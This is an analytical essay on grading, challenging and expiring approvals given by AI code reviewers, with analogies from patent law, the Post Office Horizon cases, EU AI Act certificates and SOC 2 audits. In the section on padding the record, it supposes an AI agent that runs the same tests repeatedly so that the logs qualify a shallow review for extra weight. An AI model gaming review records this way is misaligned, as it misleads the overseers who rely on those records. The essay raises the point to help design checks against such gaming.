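Suppose the retry change has a 5% chance of mishandling declined cards and a 5% chance of mishandling currencies without decimals, such as yen. The two-hour review would catch 90% of declined-card flaws but did not cover these currencies. After approval, the chance of a declined-card flaw is about 0.5%, while the chance of a currency flaw is still 5%.

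An engineer then finds a log entry that is ten times as likely to appear if the code has the kind of flaw in question. The probability of a flaw rises to about 5% if the entry concerns declined cards and to about 34% if it concerns yen. The company applies the same standard of proof in both cases, withdrawing payment code when the probability of a flaw passes about 9%, so it would keep the change if the entry concerns declined cards and withdraw it if the entry concerns yen.

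A review of one part of a program may also be evidence about the rest. A change that passes 212 tests probably has a careful author, so its yen handling may be better than average too. The company could check this by seeing whether past changes that passed their declined-card trials also had fewer currency flaws. Until it does, it can't say how large the benefit is, and assuming none is the safer mistake for code that moves money.

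A more serious objection is that people will argue about what the review examined. In *i4i*, the Supreme Court refused to vary the standard partly for this reason. An AI reviewer's logs can show which files it opened and which tests it ran, but a record that it opened a file doesn't show that it checked the file for rounding errors. Challengers can also present an old question as a new one. The patent office's notice quotes a judge's complaint about "repetitive challenges based on slightly rebranded evidence".

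The company can avoid most of these arguments by asking whether any recorded check would have come out differently if the challenger were right. For example, a customer might say that the retry code charges a card again after the bank has permanently declined it. The review examined that question if its 18 trials included a permanent decline, but not if they all used cards with insufficient funds. If the record doesn't make this clear, the company should treat the question as unexamined, so that a reviewer gains nothing by writing "payments checked" without saying how.

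### Registered rights that need a report first

A utility model raises the opposite problem, because its owner can sue even though the patent office has barely examined it. China and Japan can both require the owner to get a deeper review before enforcing the right or during the dispute.

In Japan, the owner of a utility model must give the accused infringer an official technical opinion before enforcing the right. An examiner writes the opinion after comparing the invention with earlier documents. If the owner enforces the right and it later proves invalid, she may have to pay for the harm, unless she relied on a favourable opinion or otherwise took proper care. In China, a court can require the owner to produce an evaluation report, and the accused infringer can request one too. An unfavourable opinion or report doesn't cancel the right in either country, but it makes the right much riskier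 to enforce.

A software company could treat light approvals the same way. The 30-second approval would be enough to release a low-risk change, but its author would need a deeper review before defending it against a complaint. The company would reserve deep reviews for the few approvals that somebody disputes. This wouldn't prevent harm that occurs before anyone complains, so it is a poor substitute for deep review of code that moves money.

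### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the result. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section.

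The presumption that software worked correctly looks easy to rebut. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant has to show only that the software may not have worked correctly. Whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that the software did.

The Post Office had argued for this change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. In 2000, the year the change took effect, it began prosecuting subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, over shortfalls that appeared in its accounting software, Horizon. The software was faulty, but the Post Office did not have to prove that it worked. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting (Mayer Brown, 2025). In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing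 the convictions.

The presumption did great damage even though the formal standard for rebutting it was low. To raise a doubt about Horizon, a subpostmaster needed to know how the system had failed, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, were far better placed to know that. Sometimes judges would not even consider that the computer might be wrong. A peer told the House of Lords about June Tooby, who had used an earlier Post Office system called Capture. She defended herself in court and explained why she thought the computer was wrong, but the judge dismissed her argument out of hand.

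New Law Journal reports the Ministry of Justice's view that the miscarriages came from deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. If so, better disclosure might have prevented many of them without any change to the presumption. But disclosure and the presumption are hard to separate, because a prosecutor who has to prove that the software works must first find out how it fails, and the presumption spared the Post Office that work. The presumption also applied regardless of how thoroughly anyone had tested Horizon.

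In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that defendants faced "an enormous obstacle", but objected that the amendment would also cover text messages, emails, and printouts from doctors' surgeries, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. According to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, she saw a much better case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

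By March the discussion had turned to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Lord Beamish complained that this approach "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) shows that the bill had become law by early May.

Some proposals would make the rule depend on the kind of software. The ministry suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts. This would exclude breathalyser readings and anything a device merely records, such as photographs. In its submission, the research project Probable Futures proposed three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, partly automated tools, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Legal scrutiny would depend on how complex and transparent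 a technology is, and how closely regulators oversee it.

An AI reviewer would probably belong with the complex systems, whose reliability courts would presume least. But the tiers classify the technology, not the work it did in a particular case, so a two-hour review and a 30-second review by the same model would fall in the same tier. The Law Society's view, which a peer quoted in the February debate, comes closer to addressing review depth. The Society holds that reliability should be "evidenced and demonstrated through assurance, regular review, and disclosure" of technical standards.

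For AI approvals, a challenger's access to the review record matters more than the standard of proof. A company that won't show a challenger the record should not be able to use the approval against her. Access is even more important when the review is deeper, because the challenger has more to answer and needs to know what the reviewer tested.

In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published for comment proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would not presume that machine-generated evidence is reliable. The rule would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness, if an expert giving the same evidence would have to meet the usual reliability test. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Comments closed in February 2026, and the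 rule could not take effect before December 2027.

If the payment company offered an AI approval in court as evidence that its refund code was sound, a judge applying such a rule would want to know what the reviewer did and how often it is right. The company would need more than the word "approved" to answer, and the review record and the tests with planted flaws would help. The judge would use the rule only to decide whether a jury may hear the evidence, and the jury would still decide how much to believe it.

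### Protection in court for audited AI developers

Some American proposals would let an AI developer use a successful audit against people who took no part in it. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certified developer could then have relied on the certificate in its defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

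The policy group Fathom, which backed the bill, has since promoted "independent verification organisations", which would check AI systems in a similar way. A developer that passed would gain a rebuttable presumption that it had taken proper care.

In both designs, protection depends on passing the audit and does not increase with the audit's depth. The approving authority could set a minimum by refusing to recognise a body whose checks were too weak. Above that minimum, a three-week audit that relied mostly on the company's own statements would earn the same protection as a year of testing with access to training records.

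The case for such laws is that nobody yet knows what a court will count as reasonable care in building an AI model, so a developer can't tell whether an audit will help it in court and has less reason to pay for one. A presumption also leaves the injured person a way to win, which *Riegel* denied to patients who challenged a device's design.

The injured person would have to overcome an audit she had no part in, while the developer would hold most of the evidence about what went wrong. The subpostmasters were in a similar position. Proving negligence against an AI company is already hard, and it would be harder still if the audit had been shallow or had examined something else.

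A narrower presumption would keep much of the incentive and avoid the worst of this unfairness. It would cover only the kinds of harm the auditors tested for, and only if the injured person's lawyers could read the full audit, in confidence if necessary. Suppose auditors test whether a chatbot helps with cyberattacks, and a user sues because it recommended a dangerous dose of medicine. The developer would get no presumption, however thorough the cyberattack tests were. The AI Assurance Levels' lists of what auditors cannot detect would make this rule easier to write. The lowest level's list includes undisclosed systems, so an audit at that level should not help a developer whose undisclosed system caused the harm.

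### A rule for the two payment changes

The payment company could write the following rule for its refund and retry changes. The figures are again based on a 5% chance of each kind of flaw before review. They also use an estimate that the 30-second review catches 40% of rounding errors, which is generous for a review that left no record of checking for them.

| | Refund change: rounding | Retry change: declined cards | Retry change: yen |
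|---|---|---|---|
| What the review did | Read the changed lines | Ran 18 trials | Nothing |
| Who may challenge | Anyone, including customers through support | Anyone, including customers through support | Anyone, including customers through support |
| What reopens the approval | A specific complaint | A failing test, or a problem the trials could not have caught | A specific complaint |
| Who must then prove their case | Whoever wants to keep the change | The challenger | Whoever wants to keep the change |
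| When to withdraw the change | A flaw is more than 9% likely | A flaw is more than 9% likely | A flaw is more than 9% likely |
| Evidence needed to reach 9% | About 3 times as likely if there is a flaw | About 19 times as likely if there is a flaw | About twice as likely if there is a flaw |
| What the challenger may see | The full record, or a summary for customers | The full record, or a summary for customers | The full record, or a summary for customers |

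Review depth changes what reopens an approval, who must prove their case and how strong the evidence has to be. It doesn't change the 9% threshold or who may challenge an approval, because a customer whose statement is wrong may have better evidence than any engineer.

Under this rule, the complaint about two missing cents is enough to reopen the refund approval. The support agent attaches the customer's receipt, and the wrong amount on it is far more than three times as likely if the code rounds badly as if it rounds correctly. The company turns the change off that afternoon, and the change's author has to show that it rounds correctly before the company turns it back on.

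A report of a double charge in yen gets the same treatment, even though the retry change had the deeper review. A report of a double charge after a declined card does not get it if the 18 trials would have caught that problem. The engineer on call checks the record for what the trials covered and tries to reproduce the fault. If she can write a test that fails every time, that overturns the approval at once, because a repeatable failure is far more than 19 times as likely in flawed code as in sound code.

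The threshold should be higher when withdrawing a change is dangerous. If the retry change also closed a security hole, and reopening the hole would do as much harm as the suspected flaw, the company should withdraw the change only if a flaw is more likely than not. It could instead leave the change in place and turn off retries only for yen.

When a challenge fails, the company should add the evidence and the new tests to the approval's record. The next person with the same complaint can see that someone has already checked it, and will need something new to reopen the question. Anyone with a different complaint can start from a fuller record.

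## When an approval should lapse

Nobody can challenge an approval until they notice a problem. If the card processor changes its interface and the retry code starts misreading the replies, it may be months before anyone notices, and the two-hour approval will stand the whole time. An expiry rule ends an approval without waiting for a complaint. Whether it helps to make shallow approvals expire first depends on why approvals go out of date.

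### Three causes of staleness

An approval can go stale because someone edits the approved code, or because the code's circumstances change, for example when the company starts selling in Japan. Reviewers may also improve, so that a new model can find a flaw the old one missed. In that case the approval was wrong from the start, but the flaw is now more likely to be found.

| What changes | Example | Trigger for a new review | What to review |
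|---|---|---|---|
| The approved code | An engineer edits the rounding function | The edit | The edit and whatever depends on it |
| The surroundings, with notice | The processor announces a new interface | The announcement | Every check that relied on the old interface |
| The surroundings, without notice | Banks slowly change how they word refusals | A date | The conditions the approval depended on |
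| The reviewers | A new model finds flaws that the old one missed | A better score on planted flaws | Old approvals, starting where a flaw would cost most |

Expiry dates are useful for changes that nobody announces. Approvals don't need an expiry date to deal with edits or announced changes, because the company can act on those at once. If approvals lapsed only each January and the processor changed its interface in February, the retry code would go eleven months without a check.

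### How often to renew

Suppose approvals go wrong at a rate of *r* a year, a wrong one costs *k* dollars a year until someone finds the fault, and a renewal review costs *c* dollars. Renewing every *T* years costs *c*/*T* a year in reviews. A fault is as likely to appear early in the interval as late, so on average it lasts half the interval before a review finds it. The cost per year is therefore:

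*c*/*T* + *rkT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rk*))

If a review costs $2,000, approvals go wrong at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a wrong one costs $100,000 a year until it is caught, the cheapest interval between reviews is √0.2 years, or about 5.4 months. At that interval, reviews and undetected faults together cost about $8,900 a year, compared with $12,000 for yearly reviews and about $24,800 for monthly ones.

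The estimates don't have to be precise, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one adds only 25% to the cost. Cheaper reviews shorten the best interval, but by a smaller factor than the fall in price. If an AI could do the same review for $2, a thousandth of the price, the company should renew the approval every five days, about 32 times as often.

The formula assumes that faults occur at a steady rate, that few approvals go wrong within one interval, and that only a renewal reveals a fault. If customers always reported the fault within a month, each occurrence would cost at most about $8,300. At 0.2 faults a year, the average loss would be less than $1,700 a year, so even one $2,000 review a year would cost more than it could save. Renewal by date makes sense mainly for faults that nobody would otherwise notice, such as a badly secured log file.

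The formula also assumes that a renewal always finds the fault. If each renewal instead has an independent 50% chance of finding it, a fault lasts one and a half intervals on average, and the cheapest interval falls to 3.1 months. But if the reviewer always finds one half of the faults and never the other, renewals can catch only 0.1 faults a year. The cheapest interval then rises to 7.6 months, and the remaining faults cost the same however often the company renews.

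A 50% detection rate can justify renewing approvals more often if the misses are random, or less often if they are consistent. Opus's misses in the Django test seemed mostly consistent. A company with a reviewer like that should spend less on renewals and more on a different kind of check.

### Whether shallow approvals should expire sooner

The formula doesn't include review depth because a deeper review leaves fewer flaws in the code on the day of approval but doesn't stop the card processor from changing its interface later. In the earlier example, light and deep reviews left flaws in 6.6% and 1.2% of approved changes. Suppose both kinds of approval then go wrong at a rate of 0.2 a year.

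| Time since approval | Chance of a flaw after the light review | Chance of a flaw after the deep review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 6 months | 15% | 11% |
| 1 year | 24% | 19% |
| 2 years | 37% | 34% |

The lightly reviewed change starts out more than five times as likely to be flawed as the deeply reviewed one, but after two years the two are nearly equally likely to be flawed. An old approval deserves little trust, however deep the review was, unless someone has checked the change since.

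An approval from a light review could reasonably expire sooner than one from a deep review, though repeating the light review would mostly catch new faults and miss the same old ones. If the company wants no approval in force once the chance of a flaw passes 10%, the light approval should lapse after 2.2 months and the deep one after 5.6 months. Repeating the light review would bring the chance of a flaw back down to about 6.6% at best, and the company would have to pay for another review two months later.

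Flaws that the light review missed can cause harm from the first day, so the company should look for them early, with a different method. Suppose a $2,000 check that runs the code would find 70% of the remaining flaws, and each flaw costs $100,000 a year. The check would save about $4,600 a year for a lightly reviewed change and pay for itself in about five months. For a deeply reviewed change, it would save $840 a year and take more than two years to do so. After that check, both changes can follow the same renewal schedule.

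Poor records are a better reason for a short expiry date than shallow review is. If a record lists the conditions an approval depends on, the company can start a new review when one of them changes. If these triggers catch three quarters of later faults, dated renewals have to catch only 0.05 faults a year, and the optimal interval between renewals rises from 5.4 to 10.7 months. Without a record, nobody knows which changes should trigger a review, so dated renewals have to catch all the later faults.

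### Flaws that earlier experts missed

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check that a message is authentic. It was designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

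The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The expected work to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, although larger keys remain impractical to attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user was at risk. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also treats the weakness as real. Researchers at the university helped design HAWK.

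HAWK shows that a design can pass a long expert review and still have a serious weakness that a newer reviewer finds within days. This case doesn't show how much reviewers have improved in general, because Anthropic published its strongest results first. The same model improved known attacks on three other algorithms, including the widely studied SHA-1, by less than a factor of ten.

The evidence from PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, is more complicated. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Two years earlier, outside experts had spent two months auditing PHP by reviewing code manually and testing the running software, but a limited budget restricted them to the most critical components (PHP Foundation, 2025, *PHP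 Core Security Audit Results*).

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one of the two flaws dates back to that audit. The security team couldn't agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software or causing new problems. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on someone else's server, so the work stalled and restarted for months. In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws, and the team finally understood how serious they were. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

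For the flaw that dates back to 2024, the newer reviews mainly helped people understand the danger. Greig reports no earlier sign of the other flaw, so it may be a better example of improved detection. But the 2024 audit did not cover all of PHP, and the experts may never have examined the relevant code.

With both HAWK and PHP, earlier experts had left a specific question open. Researchers knew that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack on HAWK, but not whether anyone could find one. PHP's maintainers knew about a flaw but not how to exploit it. When a better model arrives, a company should therefore start with the open questions in its old records, such as defects that a reviewer described before approving the patch anyway, as models sometimes did in the Django test.

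Better reviewers also make old flaws more dangerous, because attackers can use the same models. Once several teams had found the PHP flaws independently, it was reasonable to assume that criminals could find them too. That risk matters less for a rounding error that nobody is trying to exploit. A better model therefore makes it urgent to recheck code that strangers can attack, while for most other code it is only an opportunity to find more flaws.

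Ona already requires its head of engineering to approve a change of reviewing model. When the payment company changes its model, it could decide whether to recheck old approvals by testing the new model on the planted flaws that the old one missed. Suppose the new model finds 30% of them. Among 10,000 lightly reviewed changes, about 660 are flawed, and the new model would find about 198 of those. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also wrongly flag about 467 sound changes. If each review costs $2 and each report takes $100 of a person's time, rechecking all 10,000 changes costs about $86,500, or $440 for each flaw found. That is worth paying for payment code, but probably not for page colours.

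### Expiry rules for code, audits and certificates

GitHub cancels a Copilot approval when someone adds new code. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* describes a less strict rule planned for a tool that rates the risk of each proposed change. If someone adds commits (saved sets of edits) after the assessment, the tool will not run again, but a notice will show which version it assessed and how many commits have been added since.

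A notice that new commits have arrived takes little work and avoids a new assessment every time someone fixes a typo, but a count of commits doesn't show whether they matter. GitLab's rules give payment processing the highest risk level, "Critical". If an engineer proposed a change to a help page and then added an edit to the payment code, the change would keep its "Low" rating, with a note that one commit had arrived since. This would do little harm for now, because GitLab does not plan to use the rating to block or approve anything. If GitLab later lets the rating decide how much review a change gets, it should first make the tool run again when new commits arrive. Neither company's rule helps when the code stays the same but its surroundings change.

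For audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate specify what it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company releases the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would automatically lose its full status until someone reviewed the change. Time limits could partly serve the same purpose.

Brundage and colleagues want the timing of audits to depend on how quickly the thing being audited changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. They would review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for the model's day-to-day behaviour. Brundage and colleagues add that the level of assurance should probably affect the timing too. That would be a mistake if it only meant repeating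 shallow audits more often.

The hardest part is deciding which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody has agreed on one for AI, where behaviour can shift subtly after an update. The payment company could reuse its test for challenges and ask whether the change could alter the result of any recorded check. By that test, a new version of the processor's interface would be material because it could alter the results of all 18 card trials, while a new logo on the refund page would not.

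Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate expires after a set period, but it can also be suspended, withdrawn or restricted sooner. The European Commission's *Article 44* sets out the rules for certificates that outside assessors, called notified bodies, can issue for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. A certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and up to four years for a separate list of sensitive uses. The assessor can extend it only after reassessing the system, and must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time.

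The European Commission's *Article 43* also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If an AI system keeps learning after release, its provider can describe the expected changes in advance so that they don't count as substantial modifications. The payment company could similarly approve any retry delay within a range, say 20 to 60 seconds, so that an engineer could change it from 30 seconds to 40 without a new review.

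Four years is a long time for software. Suppose a certification costs $200,000 and, despite the rule on modifications, 5% of certificates become wrong each year without anyone noticing. The renewal formula then gives four years as the cheapest interval only if a wrong certificate costs about $500,000 a year. For a face-recognition system that police use across a whole country, the cost could easily be higher. Assessors may set shorter periods, and probably should for systems whose errors would be expensive and hard to notice.

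Systems that no outsider has assessed may have no time limit. On the list of sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can involve a notified body. For the other uses, which include screening job applicants, providers assess their own systems and receive no certificate that could expire, although a substantial modification still requires a new assessment. Expiry dates would be especially useful here, because no outside assessor checks whether the system still meets the requirements.

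Article 44 has applied since 2 August 2026, but most of the obligations that the certificates cover have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally need no assessment until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many older systems will therefore first be assessed under the Act when they are redesigned.

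### Approvals that get stronger with age

Some legal approvals become harder to challenge with age. Under American trademark law, an owner who has used a registered name continuously for five years can file a declaration that makes the registration "incontestable". Competitors can no longer object that the name merely describes the product. In 1985 the Supreme Court applied this rule to Park 'N Fly, an airport parking company, when a rival argued that its name only described the service.

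The rule makes sense because a descriptive name can become distinctive as customers learn to connect it with one business. Competitors can still object that the owner has abandoned the name, or that it has become the ordinary word for the product, as "escalator" did. Owners must also renew the registration every ten years and show that they still use the name. But nobody checks whether customers have made that connection, so some names get protection they haven't earned.

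The US patent office's presumption that owners of patents at least six years old have "settled expectations" has less support. IPWatchdog's *Stewart Says USPTO Wants Early Validity Challenges, Not Late IPRs* (2025) reports why Coke Morgan Stewart, then the office's acting director, favored early challenges. Competitors can send earlier technology to the examiner while an application is pending, or ask for a broad review in the first nine months after grant. They seldom do either, and mostly wait until someone sues them.

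An early challenge can reveal a defect before the owner invests in a factory, and the evidence is fresher. In *i4i*, nobody could check what the S4 program did because its source code no longer existed. But a company can hardly challenge every patent that might affect it one day, and a start-up founded last year could not have challenged a ten-year-old patent when it was new.

A patent's age is also weak evidence of its quality. Suppose 20% of patents are bad, and a bad one has a 2% chance of losing a challenge in its first six years. Among the patents that survive those years, 19.7% are still bad. Older patents come from a time when examiners had weaker search tools, so a better search is more likely to find prior art they missed. In some cases, the patent office has given more weight to what actually happened than to a patent's age. IPWatchdog notes that challengers could have settled expectations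 of their own if related claims had already failed.

Court challenges to the practice have had little success. The Federal Circuit has refused to intervene, stressing that the director has wide discretion and that nobody has a constitutional right to this kind of review. These refusals leave the practice in place but don't establish that it is lawful, let alone that a patent's age is a good measure of its validity.

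For approved code, time without complaints can be much better evidence if ordinary use would expose the flaw. Suppose the refund change has a 6.6% chance of containing a rounding error, and the company compares every refund with the bank's records each night. If that check has a 90% chance of catching an existing error within a month, one month without a discrepancy lowers the chance of an error to 0.7%. The company can then reasonably make the approval harder to reopen over rounding, as long as the code and its surroundings stay the same. A quiet month would be almost no evidence about a security hole that nobody had tried to use.

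Teams' reliance on old code is also a reason to withdraw it carefully. If five teams have built on the retry code for three years, turning it off overnight could do more harm than the flaw. The company should still hear the complaint and decide whether the approval was wrong, but it can fix the code in place and give the teams time to adjust.

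## How grading changes what reviewers and applicants do

The rules so far depend on an honest record of how deep each review went. But once a record of deep review lets a change skip a second review, or makes its approval harder to overturn, the change's author benefits from having that record even if the review was shallow. Whoever sells the reviews benefits from supplying it. Software teams have little experience with this problem, but patent officials and accountants have dealt with it for decades.

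### Padding the record

Suppose the payment company gives extra weight to any review that lasts an hour and runs 200 tests. An author, or an AI agent working for one, can run the same 20 tests ten times on a slow machine and qualify without lying, because the logs will correctly record an hour and 200 test runs.

Patent applicants may similarly gain by handing over hundreds of documents, even if the examiner has only a minute for each, because a challenger finds it harder to defeat a patent with a document the examiner already had. But applicants can also lose a patent for hiding a document they knew about, so a long list doesn't prove padding. Since January 2025, the US patent office has charged an extra fee, starting at $200, once an applicant's list passes 50 documents. The fee discourages padding, but it also applies to honest applicants in crowded fields.

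A better defence is to base the weight on the detection rate for planted flaws, which repeating 20 tests does not raise. Authors could then tune a reviewer to the planted flaws, so the company would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly. The company should also choose the measure itself. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors of AI developers to set their own criteria instead of accepting the ones a developer prefers.

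### Splitting changes to stay in a light tier

When review depth depends on the size of a change, authors can get a lighter review by splitting their work. At Cloudflare's published averages, four agents would review a 30-line change for 67 cents. If the author split it into three ten-line changes, only two agents would review each, for a total of 60 cents. Cloudflare's engineers may never do this, and security-sensitive files get the full review regardless of size. But people do respond to such limits. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and so many customers split their deposits to avoid the report that Congress made the practice a crime in 1986.

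Small code changes are easier to review and good teams encourage them, so forbidding splits would work badly. The company could instead add up everything an author changes in the same files within a week, choose the review tier based on the total, and show the reviewer all the pieces together. This would also help with flaws that appear only when the pieces are combined. Some unrelated small edits would get a deeper review than they need, at an extra 47 cents each on Cloudflare's figures.

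### Shopping for a lenient reviewer

An author who can choose among reviewers soon learns which one approves most often. With only one reviewer, the author can ask again. If a reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching a flaw on each review, an author who submits the same code five times has a 67% chance of at least one approval. Resubmitting would work less well on a consistent reviewer, such as Opus in the Django test, though the author could still reword the description each time.

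The law professor Wasserman (2019) told a Senate subcommittee in *Promoting the Useful Arts* that the US patent office can never definitively refuse an application, because a refused applicant can always file again. Repeat filings made up about 40% of applications in 2016, up from 11% in 1980. Approving an application is one way to stop it coming back, and her research with Michael Frakes found that when backlogs grew, the office granted more patents in the technologies where applicants refile most.

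Refiling can also be honest. Drug companies often refile to refine their claims as trials produce more information. An approval system could allow for this by keeping every earlier verdict with the code change and letting a new approval replace a rejection only if the code or the evidence has changed. A person would then have to overturn mistaken rejections, which an author can now get past by resubmitting.

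Lenient review can also lead to more lenient review. In *The Quality Factor in Patent Systems*, van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie (2010) tested the idea that easy examination attracts weak applications, which overload the examiners and make examination easier still. He judged that the European Patent Office examined applications more rigorously than the American office, and it received fewer than half as many. He takes this as support for the idea, but the European cost per claim, adjusted for population, was at least five times the American one, so price probably explains part of the difference. With an AI reviewer, a flood of weak work would still tire the people who deal with its reports, though not the reviewer itself.

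### Keeping risky work away from deep review

Authors who want the label will ask for deep review when they expect to pass. Vercel's engineers, who gained no special status from a human review, probably asked for one when they were less sure of a change. A reward for passing would discourage them from asking when unsure, just as applicants who doubt their patents would avoid gold-plating them.

Suppose the payment company has 1,000 changes and can review 100 of them deeply. Ten of the 100 payment changes are flawed, as are nine of the 900 page changes. Deep review finds 90% of flaws and light review finds 40%. If the payment changes get the deep reviews, one flawed payment change gets through. If people submitting page changes take all the deep reviews, the payment changes get light review and six flawed ones get through. Only about one in 1,000 of the changes approved after deep review would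 then be flawed, so deep review would look very reliable and the company might give the label even more weight.

Readers would still learn something from the label, since authors who volunteer probably have sound code. But the company would be paying for deep review and learning mostly that the authors are confident. It should assign deep reviews by how much harm a flaw could do, and let authors ask for more depth only when capacity is left over. Somebody would then have to estimate the harm, and authors will dispute those estimates too.

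### What fees did to patent grants

Reviewers also respond to rewards. The US patent office earns much of its income only when it grants a patent. In 2016 it spent about $4,200 examining an average application and charged a large company $1,600 for it, according to Wasserman. A refusal therefore left the office about $2,600 short. A grant brought in a $1,510 issue fee and, if the owner kept the patent for its full term, another $12,600 in renewal fees. Small applicants paid half as much.

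Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, studied whether the way the patent office is funded affects its decisions. Fees had covered about half the office's obligations until 1991, when Congress raised them by about 70% and made the office rely on them almost entirely. Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether grant rates then rose more for the applicants who bring in the most money, because comparing overall grant rates before and after would prove little when the quality of applications changes too.

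Large companies pay twice the fees that small applicants do, and patents are renewed far more often in some technologies than in others. At the fees charged when the article appeared, an extra patent would bring in about $6,800 in renewals on average in a field with a 90% renewal rate, and about $760 in a field with a 10% rate. A patent office that needed money and wanted to lower its standards as little as possible would favour large companies and high-renewal fields.

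The data cover 1983 to 2010, with an average of about 259,000 applications a year. After the reform, the grant rate for large applicants rose by 6.4 percentage points relative to the rate for small ones. The average grant rate was about 70%. For every 10 points that one technology's renewal rate was above another's, its grant rate rose by 5.9 points more.

The effect was stronger when the office was short of money. The estimates imply that the gap between large and small applicants widened by about 5.6 points when the office's finances were average and by 9.7 points when they were a quarter worse. The gap also widened more in years when the office could spend what it expected to collect (about 12 points) than in years when Congress held some of it back (3 points).

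The study compares changes over time, so a permanent advantage for large companies, such as better lawyers, can't explain the results. The gap wasn't widening before 1991, but it took several years to appear afterwards, so something else that helped large applicants in the late 1990s could explain part of it. The study shows that grants moved with the money, but it doesn't show that the extra patents were bad. The pattern is more consistent with an office trying to cover its costs than with one trying to grow as large as it can.

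Anyone buying AI reviews should worry about leniency. A company that sells AI reviews and loses customers when it blocks too much has a more direct reason to be lenient than a patent examiner, who earns no commission on fees. That reason is stronger when the company is running out of cash.

### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

In compliance work, the company under review usually chooses and pays the reviewer. A business that wants to sell software to a bank or hospital often needs a SOC 2 report on how it protects customers' data. AI developers use these reports too, and Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose such security credentials on their websites.

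The company describes its system and its controls, such as a rule that someone other than the author must approve every code change. An independent accounting firm then tests the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the firm judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, it might pick 25 code changes and check that each was approved.

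The Journal of Accountancy stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. It contains the accountants' opinion, and a Type 2 report also lists their tests and any failures they found, so it already records how deep the review was. But a buyer who asks only whether a supplier "has SOC 2" ignores that record, and a supplier selling to such buyers has a strong incentive to hire the fastest and cheapest firm.

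Companies now use software to collect the evidence. It connects to their cloud accounts, reads the settings, checks that every employee uses a second login step, drafts policies and gathers everything for the auditor. This replaces weeks of screenshots and can cover every account instead of a sample. The software can't shorten the months over which a Type 2 auditor has to see the controls working. In February, before the best-known dispute became public, the Journal of Accountancy (2026) reported accountants' warnings that a push for high-volume SOC work could reduce quality and objectivity.

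### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold this kind of automation. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company promised to use AI agents to get customers through compliance in days instead of weeks or months, and by January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claims to be a former client of the AI start-up Delve alleged that the company produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that then rubber-stamped them, and skipped major requirements while telling clients they complied fully (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The start-up accelerator Y Combinator later removed Delve from its directory (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026).

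Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the results, and that customers may bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network. It also says that the "pre-filled" board minutes were templates for customers to correct, and that reports look alike because they follow common standards. Delve later accused the writer of mixing fabricated claims with data taken out of context.

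The allegations remain unproven. The student newspaper The Tech and the security research firm IANS both describe them conditionally, and neither confirms that any particular report was false. Y Combinator's decision doesn't prove them either, since an investor may leave a company over bad publicity alone.

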